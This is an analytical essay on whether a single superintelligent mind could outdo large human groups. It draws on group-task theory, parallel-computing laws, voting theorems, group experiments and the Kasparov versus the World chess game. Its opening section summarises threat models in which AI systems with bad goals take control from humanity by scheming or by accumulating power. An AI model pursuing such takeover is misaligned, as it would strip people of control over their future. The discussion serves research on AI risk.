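# Can one much more intelligent individual do what no large group of humans can?

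## What is being claimed, and what has to be fixed before it can be judged

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that one sufficiently intelligent individual could do things that no number of ordinary people could do together. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain people care about. The claim mostly appears as a premise in arguments that one AI system could overpower humanity.

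Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) divides the basic argument into three parts: superhuman AI systems, if anyone builds them, will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be bad for humans; and systems with bad goals will be able to take control of the future from humans. The premise about individuals and groups belongs to the third part. Grace describes two ways AI systems might take control. On the fast route, they destroy humanity quickly through extraordinary skill at technology design or scheming, possibly after a cycle of self-improvement. On the slow route, they accumulate power and resources because their greater intelligence makes them better at getting both. The fast route depends more on the premise, since it sets one system or a few against the combined work of everyone else.

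The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that one AI project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to achieve its goals on a global scale. In his review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage thought the possibility was worth serious research but far from settled. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Hanson could see no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world.

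### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his third chapter Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, repeats his example of a software emulation of a brain that runs a million times faster than the original and would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The definition doesn't require any thought that a human could not have. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, uses a typical human mind as the baseline, and a thousand years of typical thinking may not achieve as much as a thousand years of Einstein's.

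A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present mind or organisation. It is good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and adding minds or organising them better improves it. According to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to this form but do not reach it. Nor does present-day humanity, although it outperforms any single person.

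A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Grace's 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, adds that it need not be better or faster at the things humans can already do, while *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, requires at least human speed. Bostrom compared the idea to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have some specific mental ability and people who lack it. The discussion under *Superintelligence 5* raised a more concrete candidate, the "codic cortex" imagined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of superintelligence. This part of the mind would model running computer code much as the visual system handles a scene, and someone who had it would have little reason ever to write a bug. But human programmers already know how to prove code correct,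 and they usually skip the proof because it costs more than finding the bugs later, so the advantage of a codic cortex would partly be that it made correct code less expensive.

Bostrom also distinguished direct reach, which is what a form of superintelligence can do by itself, from indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building another form. The three forms differ in direct reach because each is suited to different tasks. Bostrom took their indirect reach to be the same, since a very fast mind could use its extra centuries to design a better mind, and a very large, well-run collective could design one too. But if people could eventually build a superintelligence, then anything it does is within their indirect reach, and the claim that no group could do it is false almost by definition. The claim is therefore only interesting for direct reach, or for indirect reach with a deadline.

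Grace was unsure that the three forms are three distinct ways of being better. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Similarly, a mind can do the same things faster or do better things, and a collective seemed to her to be a means to one or the other. A collective can only speed up work that divides into parts, loses more to communication than a single fast mind does, and has no member that runs as fast. In her example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. She concluded that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective can do at least as well. She considered one exception, the diversity of knowledge and approaches in a group, but discounted it because a fast mind could try different approaches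 at different times.

### Four versions of the claim

Two people who disagree about the claim can easily be disagreeing about different things, because it has four versions:

- The individual is faster: it reaches the same result sooner than the group.
- The individual is cheaper: it reaches the same result at lower cost.
- The individual can do something that the group cannot do in practice, with realistic time, people and resources.
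- The individual can do something that the group cannot do in principle, with no limit on any of these.

Price gets less attention than it should. An earlier guide from the same *Superintelligence Reading Group* pointed out that "human-level" AI may mean a machine that matches a human at any price or one that does so for what a human costs, and that the two have quite different social implications.

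Evidence for one version of the claim does not carry over to another, as a hypothetical job shows. Suppose someone wants a million calculations done, each of which takes the previous answer as its input, with no shortcut. Clerks working by hand, in shifts around the clock, need ten minutes per calculation, and the individual needs one second. The clerks finish in about nineteen years and the individual in under twelve days, which is 600 times faster. The individual may still cost more. If an hour of its time costs a thousand times a clerk's hourly wage, the job costs about 167,000 times that wage when the clerks do it and 278,000 times when the individual does.

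If the individual's price fell to one clerk's wage, it would cost 600 times less than the clerks, but they could still do the job for anyone willing to pay and wait. If the answer is useless after a month, the clerks can do the job in principle but not in practice. Adding a million clerks would barely help, because each calculation can't start until the previous one is finished.

In this example, the individual beat the clerks in practice through speed alone and used no idea that a clerk could not follow, so this kind of success is not evidence of quality superintelligence. The result also depends on the job being serial. If the million calculations had been independent, a million clerks would have finished in ten minutes and the individual would have lost by eleven days.

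Better quality of thinking can also let an individual do a task that is out of the group's practical reach. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* said that a steady gain in speed steadily shortens every task, whereas a steady gain in quality can make the time for certain tasks drop suddenly. For example, a better search method may make a hopeless search short.

The in-principle version is by far the hardest to defend. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. People can follow those rules with pencil and paper, so, as Bostrom noted, humans can in principle solve every problem that a computer can. Commenters raised two difficulties. The first is that people make mistakes, and one commenter who had worked through a Turing machine by hand in a class doubted that even a massive team could manage it. Another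 replied that if people fail at, say, 5% of operations, they can organize the work to tolerate the errors, which seems right for a question about principle. The second and more serious difficulty is that somebody has to choose the procedure. A monkey with an absurdly fast computer would know that it wants bananas but have no idea how to use the computer to get them. The Turing machine argument shows only that a group could carry out any procedure a computer can, and such a group might still be unable to find the right one.

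### What a comparison has to state

A group's size means little unless its members' ability is also specified. Bostrom supposed that a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein turns up at least once in every 10 billion people, and imagined a planet, MegaEarth, populous enough to have 700,000 of them alive at once. At exactly one in 10 billion, a random million people have about one chance in ten thousand of including such a scientist, and the eight billion or so people now alive should include fewer than one on average. A random million people are therefore a very different opponent from a million who include Einstein. If the group may recruit anyone, one member may do the decisive work, and the contest is then between two individuals.

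We also need to specify how the group is organised. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined MoltBook, a large society of autonomous AI agents, and found that the society did no better than individual frontier models on hard reasoning problems and often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts got no reply. Human groups may do better or worse than AI agents, but the result is a reason not to judge what a group can do by its size.

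Time and tools alone can decide the outcome. The clerks who needed nineteen years by hand would need well under a minute with a laptop. Grace argues that an advanced AI system should be compared with humans who have the best AI tools of the day. In her example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. By this standard, the human side improves every year. The terms of the comparison must also specify whether the group may build new tools once the clock has started, because doing so would bring indirect reach back into the comparison.

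The claim also has to specify what counts as one individual, since an AI system might run as many copies. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky thought it mattered little whether a system is "a hundred agents or a single agency" if it behaves coherently from the outside. He may well be right when it comes to predicting what the system will do to the world, but the distinction matters a lot for judging whether individuals can outdo groups, because a hundred coordinated copies are themselves a group and their success would count in favour of groups. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the coordination of many AI agents as one plausible path to superintelligence. Even a single model may not clearly be one individual, since *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "society of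 thought" inside every reasoning model.

### Two views of where ability comes from

Yudkowsky and Bostrom think that the quality of a mind matters most. On this view, large gaps in cognitive ability, such as the one between chimpanzees and humans, produce large gaps in what a creature can do to its surroundings. The more intelligent mind uses strategies that the less intelligent one would not recognise as strategies. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in 1517 who sees the design of a modern air conditioner. That person could not tell in advance that the machine would cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. He also thinks that human geniuses are a poor guide to what is possible, because all humans share nearly the same brain design and occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Brundage reports a related comparison that Bostrom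 borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

Grace and François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, attribute most of what humans can do to groups and their accumulated culture. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to the shared discoveries of everyone who lived between them, and to institutions that let many people coordinate. She adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of almost mythical ability. Chollet, in the essay to which Yudkowsky was replying, describes human brains as modules in a much larger cognitive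 system, civilisation, and expects civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, to create superhuman AI. Grace does not conclude from this that AI systems would be weak, and her best guess is that they would absorb humanity's stock of knowledge and coordinate with one another more easily than people do. She objects to expecting a whole society's output from an entity somewhat smarter than one person. Yudkowsky has a much larger gap in mind, a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's that thinks a million times faster, and one can accept Grace's point about the smaller gap without rejecting his about the larger one.

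## What a large group can do, by kind of task

A group of ordinary people can make up for a large gap in ability on some tasks and almost no gap on others. We can estimate the most that a particular group could achieve by working out how its members' contributions combine into a result and applying the formula that fits. Disagreements about what groups can do are mostly about which formula fits a task.

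The psychologist Ivan Steiner published the standard classification of group tasks in 1972. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) describe its main classes in *Group Performance and Leadership*. In an additive task, such as pulling a weight together, the members' outputs add up, so the group's potential grows in proportion to its size. In a disjunctive task, the group has to choose one member's proposal, such as a solution to a problem, and can do as well as its best member. In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed, so a party of climbers on one rope moves at the speed of the slowest.

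A group succeeds at a disjunctive task if at least one member does. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the group's chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 50%, two people have a 75% chance and twenty people fail less than once in a million times, so a twenty-first adds almost nothing. Group size matters far more when *p* is small. If each person has a one in a million chance, a million people have a 63% chance and five million have a 99% chance. But if *p* is zero for everyone, the group's chance is zero at any size.

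In a conjunctive task the chance of success is *p*^*n*, which falls as the group grows. If each climber has a 95% chance of getting past an overhang, ten climbers have a 60% chance of all succeeding, and a hundred have a 0.6% chance. Likewise, if each participant in a plan has one chance in a thousand of talking, a plan with a thousand participants has a 37% chance of staying secret. In such tasks one individual beats a large group without being any more intelligent than its members. A group can do better if it can divide the task, for example by sending the best climbers ahead to fix ropes for the others.

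These figures describe what psychologists call a group's potential, which they calculate from what the members would do separately. Real groups often fall short of it because people coordinate badly or try less hard when others are working too. Groups can occasionally exceed it, if working together makes the members more capable or more motivated.

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations are strongly superhuman only on tasks that many people can work on in parallel. Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Engineers can divide up the design of an airliner, but choosing a move in Go is closer to Steiner's disjunctive case,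 because the company has to settle on one proposal and good judgement about the whole board can't be divided among players. Yudkowsky also mentions Garry Kasparov's win at chess against a large team on the internet.

He also claims that corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and that companies are often worse strategists than their smartest employee. This claim matters more to the argument about AI takeover than the airliner example does, but it has less support. He fairly notes that nobody knows how to pool people's strategic judgement the way prediction markets pool forecasts, but he gives no measured comparison of companies with their employees. Defending against an AI system would also involve plenty of work that can be divided among many people, such as searching for intrusions or building equipment.

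### Work that divides, and the part that doesn't

Even work that divides well usually has some part that must wait for another. Amdahl (1967) used this to argue against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but would almost certainly not cut it to a third of its size. The housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing, however many processors it had.

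The general formula is now called Amdahl's law. If *s* is the share of the work that is serial, *n* workers are 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one. As *n* grows, (1 − *s*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. If 90% of the work is parallel, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and no group, however large, is more than ten times as fast.

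A fast individual does not have this problem, because extra speed shortens the serial part too. On the same job, an individual eleven times as fast as an ordinary worker finishes before a group of ordinary workers of any size. If only 1% of the job is serial, the individual must be more than a hundred times as fast to be sure of finishing first. To beat an emulation that runs a million times faster than a person, a group would need more than a million members and a job with a serial share below one in a million. Very few jobs are like that, so the emulation would finish almost any fixed piece of work first.

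Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that the amount of work is usually not fixed. His team at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but the team reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 by increasing the size of the problem with the number of processors. Someone who acquires a thousand processors normally runs a more detailed simulation rather than the same one in less time, and nearly all the added detail is parallel work. If the running time stays constant and a share *s* of that time goes on serial work, the speed-up with *n* processors is *n* − (*n* − 1)*s*, which increases without limit as processors are added. A hundred workers who spend 10% of their time on serial work do about as much as one worker would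 in 90 times as long.

Amdahl's formula can be used to calculate how soon a group can finish a given job, and Gustafson's to calculate how big a job it can finish in a given time. A million chemists can't get the result of a year-long experiment in a week, but they can run a million such experiments at once. Gustafson's formula seems to fit much scientific research, while Amdahl's seems to fit an emergency in which people need one particular answer quickly.

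Neither formula includes the time people spend talking to each other. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Fred Brooks pointed out that if each part of a task must be separately coordinated with every other part, the coordination effort grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of pairs among *n* workers. Three workers form three pairs, ten form 45 and a thousand form 499,500. New workers also need training. In his example, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work, but the work planned for the first month takes them two. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them, so three person-months go to unplanned training. The work also has to be divided again among five people. At the end of that month the project is as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, is that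 adding people to a late software project makes it later.

When every worker has to coordinate with every other, adding people can slow a job down. Suppose a job contains 10,000 hours of perfectly divisible work and each worker has to spend an hour meeting with every other worker. A hundred people would take 199 hours, including 99 hours of meetings. A thousand would take 1,009 hours, including 999 hours of meetings. The job goes fastest with about a hundred people, and adding more makes it take longer.

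But groups can avoid most of those meetings. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post about whether organisations are already superhuman intelligences, pointed out that engineers build computer networks in which total communication grows only as *n* log *n*. One example is the domain name system, which looks up the addresses of websites. Each machine in such a network deals with only a few others, in a branching structure. If the thousand workers could organise themselves like this, and each spent about ten hours communicating (the base-2 logarithm of a thousand), they would finish in 20 hours. Designers of AI teams also avoid making every pair communicate separately. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single AI agent with four ways of organising several. For agents that debate with one another,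 it counts the communication overhead as the number of agents times the number of rounds.

Another commenter doubted that every problem divides so neatly, and I think the remaining disagreement is about this. A branching structure works when the people on one part of a job can learn all they need to know about another part from a short message. Yudkowsky suspects that some problems require one big brain with a lot of internal communication. For those problems, a manager's summary would leave out whatever mattered, and Brooks's count would be closer to the truth.

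### Votes

In some tasks the group has to judge which of two answers is right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote can be far more reliable than any one voter. His theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and votes independently of the others. The majority's reliability then rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty. If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

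The same arithmetic works against the group when each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 1,001 members is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 0.1% of the time. On questions where intuition misleads most people, adding voters therefore makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not secure it, because voters who never speak to each other still share evidence, concepts and methods, and misleading evidence can mislead many of them at once. Suppose the evidence points the right way in three cases out of four, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. In the fourth case it points the wrong way, and each voter is right 40% of the time. The average voter is right 55% of the time overall, but a majority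 vote of 1,001 voters is right in only about 75% of cases, and adding a billion more would not improve on that. In the entry's more realistic version of the theorem, the evidence available to a very large group limits how accurate it can be.

Adding weaker members can also make a vote less accurate. An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a committee with two people who are each right 55% of the time, because the majority of the three is right only 75% of the time. It would take about 160 people who are each right 55% of the time, voting independently, to match the expert. A vote also only chooses among answers that somebody has already proposed.

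### The best of many attempts

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a toy model of how a corporation might come up with ideas. Everyone proposes one idea and the company uses the best. The quality of each person's idea follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Miles ran a simulation and reported that a hundred people produced ideas about 25% better than one person's, while a thousand people got only to around 135. The exact values for the distribution he described are higher, about 150 and 165, but they flatten out in the same way. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give these results:

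| People | Expected best idea, in standard deviations above the mean | On Miles's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 111 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 197 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 229 |

The expected best of *n* attempts is at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly as *n* increases. The best idea from a hundred people is expected to be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and adding another 999,900 people raises that by only 2.4. If an individual's ordinary ideas were seven standard deviations above the human average, 10 billion people would have only about a 1% chance of producing one as good.

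Much of this depends on assuming a bell curve. Some quantities, such as wealth, have a much longer upper tail. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, the best attempt gets ten times better whenever the group grows a hundredfold, so large groups would be far stronger than in Miles's model. Nobody has a natural scale for the quality of ideas, so it's hard to know which curve to use.

The model also holds only if the attempts are independent, and Miles acknowledged that they aren't. People who read the same textbooks tend to have, and miss, the same good ideas. If half of the variation in quality comes from something the whole group shares, the expected best of a million attempts drops from 4.9 standard deviations to 3.4, about the same as for 2,000 independent attempts.

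Finally, someone has to recognise the best idea. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use the term "eureka effect" for people seeing at once that a correct solution is correct. Without this effect, a group can reject the right answer even when a member has found it. They describe a 1954 study in which E. Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-man US Air Force crews. One crew in ten failed to adopt the right answer when the pilot had found it before the discussion, compared with a third of crews when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

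Miles made the same point with rockets. Almost anyone can tell that a rocket is bad after it explodes, but telling from the blueprints takes nearly the same skills as designing one that works. His other example was a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. A company of Go players would probably have rejected it even if one of them had suggested it. If a verifier sometimes passes bad attempts, it will pass more of them as the number of attempts grows.

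Miles concluded that such a team can never have an idea that no human could have. That is true in his model, where each idea comes entirely from one person. But it doesn't follow for the design of an airliner, because no single person ever has the whole design in mind.

### When each step depends on the last

The hardest tasks for a group are those in which one insight leads to the next. Suppose a problem needs ten insights in order, and an ordinary person has a 0.1 probability of finding each one. If people can check only the finished solution, a complete attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.1^10, or once in 10 billion. If they can also check their work halfway through, each half takes about 100,000 attempts, so the whole problem takes about 200,000. If they can check every step as they reach it, they need about ten tries per step, or about 100 in all.

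A mind with a 0.9 probability of finding each step gets through all ten 35% of the time without checking along the way, so it would need about three attempts. It is only nine times as likely as a person to get any one step right, but about 3.5 billion times as likely to get all ten right. Small advantages per step multiply in a long chain, and this is probably the best argument that one individual could outdo a very large group.

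Even so, if all eight billion people alive each made one independent attempt at the ten-step problem, there would be a 55% chance that at least one succeeded, provided that someone could check eight billion solutions. At twenty steps, their chance would be less than one in a billion, while the better mind would still succeed 12% of the time. But if every step could be checked along the way, ordinary people would need only about 200 tries to complete twenty steps. Fifty people working on the same step at the same time would almost always solve it in one round, and they would finish the ten-step problem in ten rounds about 95% of the time.

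In the example, checking doesn't help if one of the ten steps has zero probability of success for every member. The group stops there, however many members it has. So the dispute depends on whether people can split a task into steps and check them, and on whether at least one person has some chance at each step. Yudkowsky's air conditioner shows how hard the second condition is to judge from outside. Nobody in 1517 could have gone straight to the finished design, and an observer at the time might have put the chance at zero. But people reached it over the following centuries through intermediate discoveries that someone could make and others could test.

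### Whether better organisation can supply the checks

Whether people can check a step is partly up to them. Programmers write tests for each piece of a program, engineers build prototypes, and mathematicians break a long proof into lemmas that others can verify separately. Each practice lets people test the work at many points instead of only at the end.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that does this with language models. It splits a long task into single steps and gives each one to a separate model call. It corrects errors at each step and discards answers whose form suggests that the model has gone wrong. Splitting the task creates a million places to fail, but it also lets the system catch an error before the next step builds on it.

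A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can work. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of steps has essentially no chance of getting through a million steps without one. If eleven such people each do every step, their mistakes are independent, and the group takes the majority's answer each time, the majority is wrong less than once in two billion steps. The group then gets through all million steps without a mistake more than 99.9% of the time. A well-organised group can therefore be much more reliable than its members on a serial task, although it will be no faster than one of them. This also answers the earlier doubt about whether people could work through a Turing machine by hand.

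In *How to build a superintelligence*, DRMacIver argues that people have hardly begun to exploit such possibilities. He regards groups as superintelligences that humans have been able to build for about 100,000 years, mostly without deliberate design. His main example is an experiment, described by Nigel Cross, in which people played the part of the computer in a computer-aided design system. MacIver thinks the researchers built something in one day that was in some ways better than any tool since, and then dropped it. This is weak evidence for how much organisation could add, because it rests on an enthusiastic reading of a single experiment. The silent agents of MoltBook do at least fit his view that an undesigned crowd can waste most of its members' ability.

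The reply has two limits. First, MAKER needs a task that someone already knows how to divide into steps, whereas in research people often don't know the steps until they have finished. Second, people can't tell how good some steps are when they take them. An opening move in a war or a negotiation may look foolish for months before it proves decisive, and until then the only available check is the judgement of people who may not understand it. A group can greatly improve its procedures and still be unable to tell that such a move is right.

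## Experiments that compare groups of people with single people

Psychologists have compared groups with single people for about a century, and the groups have usually done better. But a group can do better than its average member by letting a better member answer for everyone. Few experiments compare the group with its best member or with an outside expert, which is necessary to test whether ordinary people can match an exceptional individual by working together.

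### Small groups solving problems

Several early studies compared groups with individuals in general. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of such studies, describes a 1924 experiment in which Gordon asked people to estimate an object's weight. The average of a group's estimates was more accurate than a single estimate, and larger groups gave more accurate averages. In 1936 Gurnee found that groups learned mazes faster than individuals and made fewer false moves. In 1938 Thorndike found that groups were better at completing vocabulary items, limericks and crosswords, but not at making up crosswords. Making up a crossword may be harder to share because all the words have to fit one another, but a single exception is weak evidence for this.

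In 1932 Shaw timed individuals and groups of four on reasoning problems and word puzzles. On the problems that someone solved, the groups succeeded much more often than the individuals. Nobody solved the last two, alone or in a group, even though the group members caught each other's mistakes on them. Most of the suggestions that the groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

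In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out that Shaw's groups need not have gained anything from discussion, because a group succeeds at a disjunctive task if any one member can solve it. If one person in five can solve a problem, 59% of groups of four will contain a solver, so groups will solve it almost three times as often as individuals even if the other members contribute nothing.

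Lorge and Solomon's second model covers problems with several stages, where different members can solve different stages. If a problem has two stages and each person has a 45% chance of solving each, about 20% of people solve it alone, but a group of four that pools its progress succeeds 83% of the time. Neither model assumes that people think better in a group than alone.

A fairer test compares a group of four with four people who work separately, and the group doesn't always do better. According to *Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size* (2023), Taylor, Berry and Block found in 1958 that people working alone produced more unrepeated ideas than people working in groups. They suspected that being in a group leads people to think along similar lines. If so, talking makes the members of a group less independent than Miles's model assumes.

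Groups did pass the test in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), a study led by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin. Each of ten letters stood for a different number, and participants had to work out the code. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, made a guess about the code and learned whether it was right. For example, if the numbers are 0 to 9 and A + B gives CD, C must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. An equation with more letters can reveal more but takes more reasoning to interpret.

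Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex equations and needed fewer trials to finish than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Scientific American reported that pairs did only as well as two people working apart. Groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) used cryptarithmetic, another kind of puzzle in which letters stand for digits, and found that groups of three also beat the best of three people working separately.

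These two studies are good evidence that a group can do more than any of its members could alone. A group that adopted its best member's solution would only have tied with that member. But the best individual in such a comparison isn't very exceptional. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of five people picked at random is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than 88% of people. Laughlin's participants also learned after each guess whether it was right.

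In Laughlin's study, groups of more than three people did no better than groups of three. Taylor and Faust had found something similar in 1952 with a game like twenty questions, in which groups beat individuals but groups of four did no better than pairs. Experiments with five people solving short puzzles can't show what five thousand could do, or what people could do in a year. Still, nothing in these experiments suggests that the advantage keeps growing as groups get larger.

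### Collective intelligence as a trait

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in groups, using tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiations over limited resources and games of checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. AI Impacts reports that a group's performance across tasks had more to do with how well its members coordinated than with their average intelligence or that of the most intelligent member. *Collective Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Krause (2026), adds that groups did better when members took turns and approached problems in different ways.

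Two papers challenged this in 2017. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in their own experiments that members' IQs explained most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single general factor. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies. They found a general factor and concluded that how a group works together predicts it better than the skill of individual members does.

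If Riedl and colleagues are right, better organisation could get a lot more out of ordinary people, whereas Bates and Gupta's findings suggest that a group mainly needs abler members to improve. Both sides compared groups with other groups, so neither result shows whether even the best group could beat its own best member.

### Deliberation in larger groups

In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) puts the ideal size for a conversation at four to seven people and writes that above 15 or 20, a discussion turns into one person presenting to the rest. Thinkscape, a platform from his company, Unanimous AI, divides a large group into many small conversations. A language model in each conversation picks out the main points and passes them to the others, so a good argument can spread through the whole group.

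The gains he reports are large, but he has a commercial interest in them, and he mostly compares groups with their average members. About 240 people who used the platform to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar were off by 12%, compared with 55% for the average individual and 25% for a pooled estimate from a survey. Groups of 35 took an IQ test together and scored 128, while their median member scored 100. The best of 35 people drawn at random from the general population would score about 132 on average, so the groups might have done as well by finding their highest scorer and copying that person's answers.

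Rosenberg's other results are even weaker. Groups of 25 sports fans, with AI agents supplying statistics, played fantasy baseball and reached the 73rd percentile. The best of 25 typical players would reach about the 96th, although in any one week that player might just be lucky. In a brainstorming study with groups of 75, participants said they preferred the platform to an ordinary chat room, but that doesn't measure how good their ideas were. Rosenberg writes that the goal should be to outperform every participant, but none of these results shows a group doing that.

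Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes experiments with a more modest result. Some groups watched a video that told them to break a numerical question into smaller estimates, a method named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Others watched one that told them to share their initial guesses. The groups that learned Fermi's method made errors about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller. People who tried the method alone didn't get the same benefit, so talking seems to have helped the groups use it. This is evidence that a good procedure improves a group, but not that the group does better than its best member.

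Krause expects group performance to rise quickly with size and then level off. He also notes that human groups don't always beat individuals. Members may have an interest in a particular answer, copy one another or lack the knowledge to judge the problem, and larger groups often take longer to decide.

### Kasparov against the World

From 21 June to 22 October 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played White against anyone on the internet who wanted to vote on Black's moves. The game set thousands of people against someone far better than nearly all of them, on a task that took months, which no laboratory study has done. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky had this game in mind when he mentioned a large team losing to one player.

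Kasparov moved every other day, and the World then had until the next morning to vote. It played the move with the most votes. Four players aged 14 to 19 served as official coaches, and each recommended a move. Microsoft (1999), the host, counted more than 58,000 voters over the whole game, but *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number voting at about 5,000. About 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The others gathered on a forum, where 10 to 20 people became the regular and respected analysts.

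Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach and the US women's champion, did the most to turn these people into a team. She built a public tree of possible moves and replies and added the best ideas and refutations from the forum and grandmasters, so anyone could see which lines others had already ruled out. At move 10 she proposed a queen move that no one had played in a recorded game, and from then until move 50 the World always followed her advice. At move 18 the other three coaches all recommended a different move, which got 35% of the vote to 43% for hers.

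The ideas came from many people. Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, explain that Krush found the queen move herself while looking at positions on an old pocket set. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman came up with the 15th move. The 18th came from another grandmaster, Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship in Las Vegas while the game was still under way. One of Krush's favourite moves, the 26th, came from someone who posted as "Yasha".

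According to Nielsen, Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning in *Kasparov versus the World*, and he said he put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. In the endgame, the World's voting system began to fail. Marko and Haworth report that a weak pawn move narrowly won the vote at move 51, and some people then claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but one team member then showed it was possible by casting 5% of the votes for another move himself.

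At move 52 two coaches backed an inferior king move, and it got slightly more votes than the one Krush and the forum wanted. At move 54 the World advanced a pawn and reached a position that was lost against perfect play, although Kasparov might have needed 83 more moves to give checkmate. Analysis after the game suggested that a queen move would have drawn instead.

Kasparov's 58th move then reached Krush late because of an e-mail problem, and her reply never appeared on the site. The voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly, and the World resigned four moves later, with 51% of voters in favour. The e-mail problem probably only hastened the defeat, though many members blamed it for the loss. In a computer analysis described in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, Peter Karrer found that White would have won even after Krush's move.

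Kasparov beat the World, a team of 58,000 people, but he had help. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* recounts that he consulted other strong players and that he used a chess program before announcing the final mate. He could also read the World's discussions on the public forum. The World used chess programs too.

The World also played far above its average member. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and on some others up to 10% were for moves that experts thought obviously bad. These votes did little harm because they were scattered. As a reader of Nielsen's essay pointed out, a typical position offers about 30 moves. If half the voters choose at random and the other half split evenly between two sensible moves, the random voters give each move less than 2% of the total vote, while the others give each sensible move 25%.

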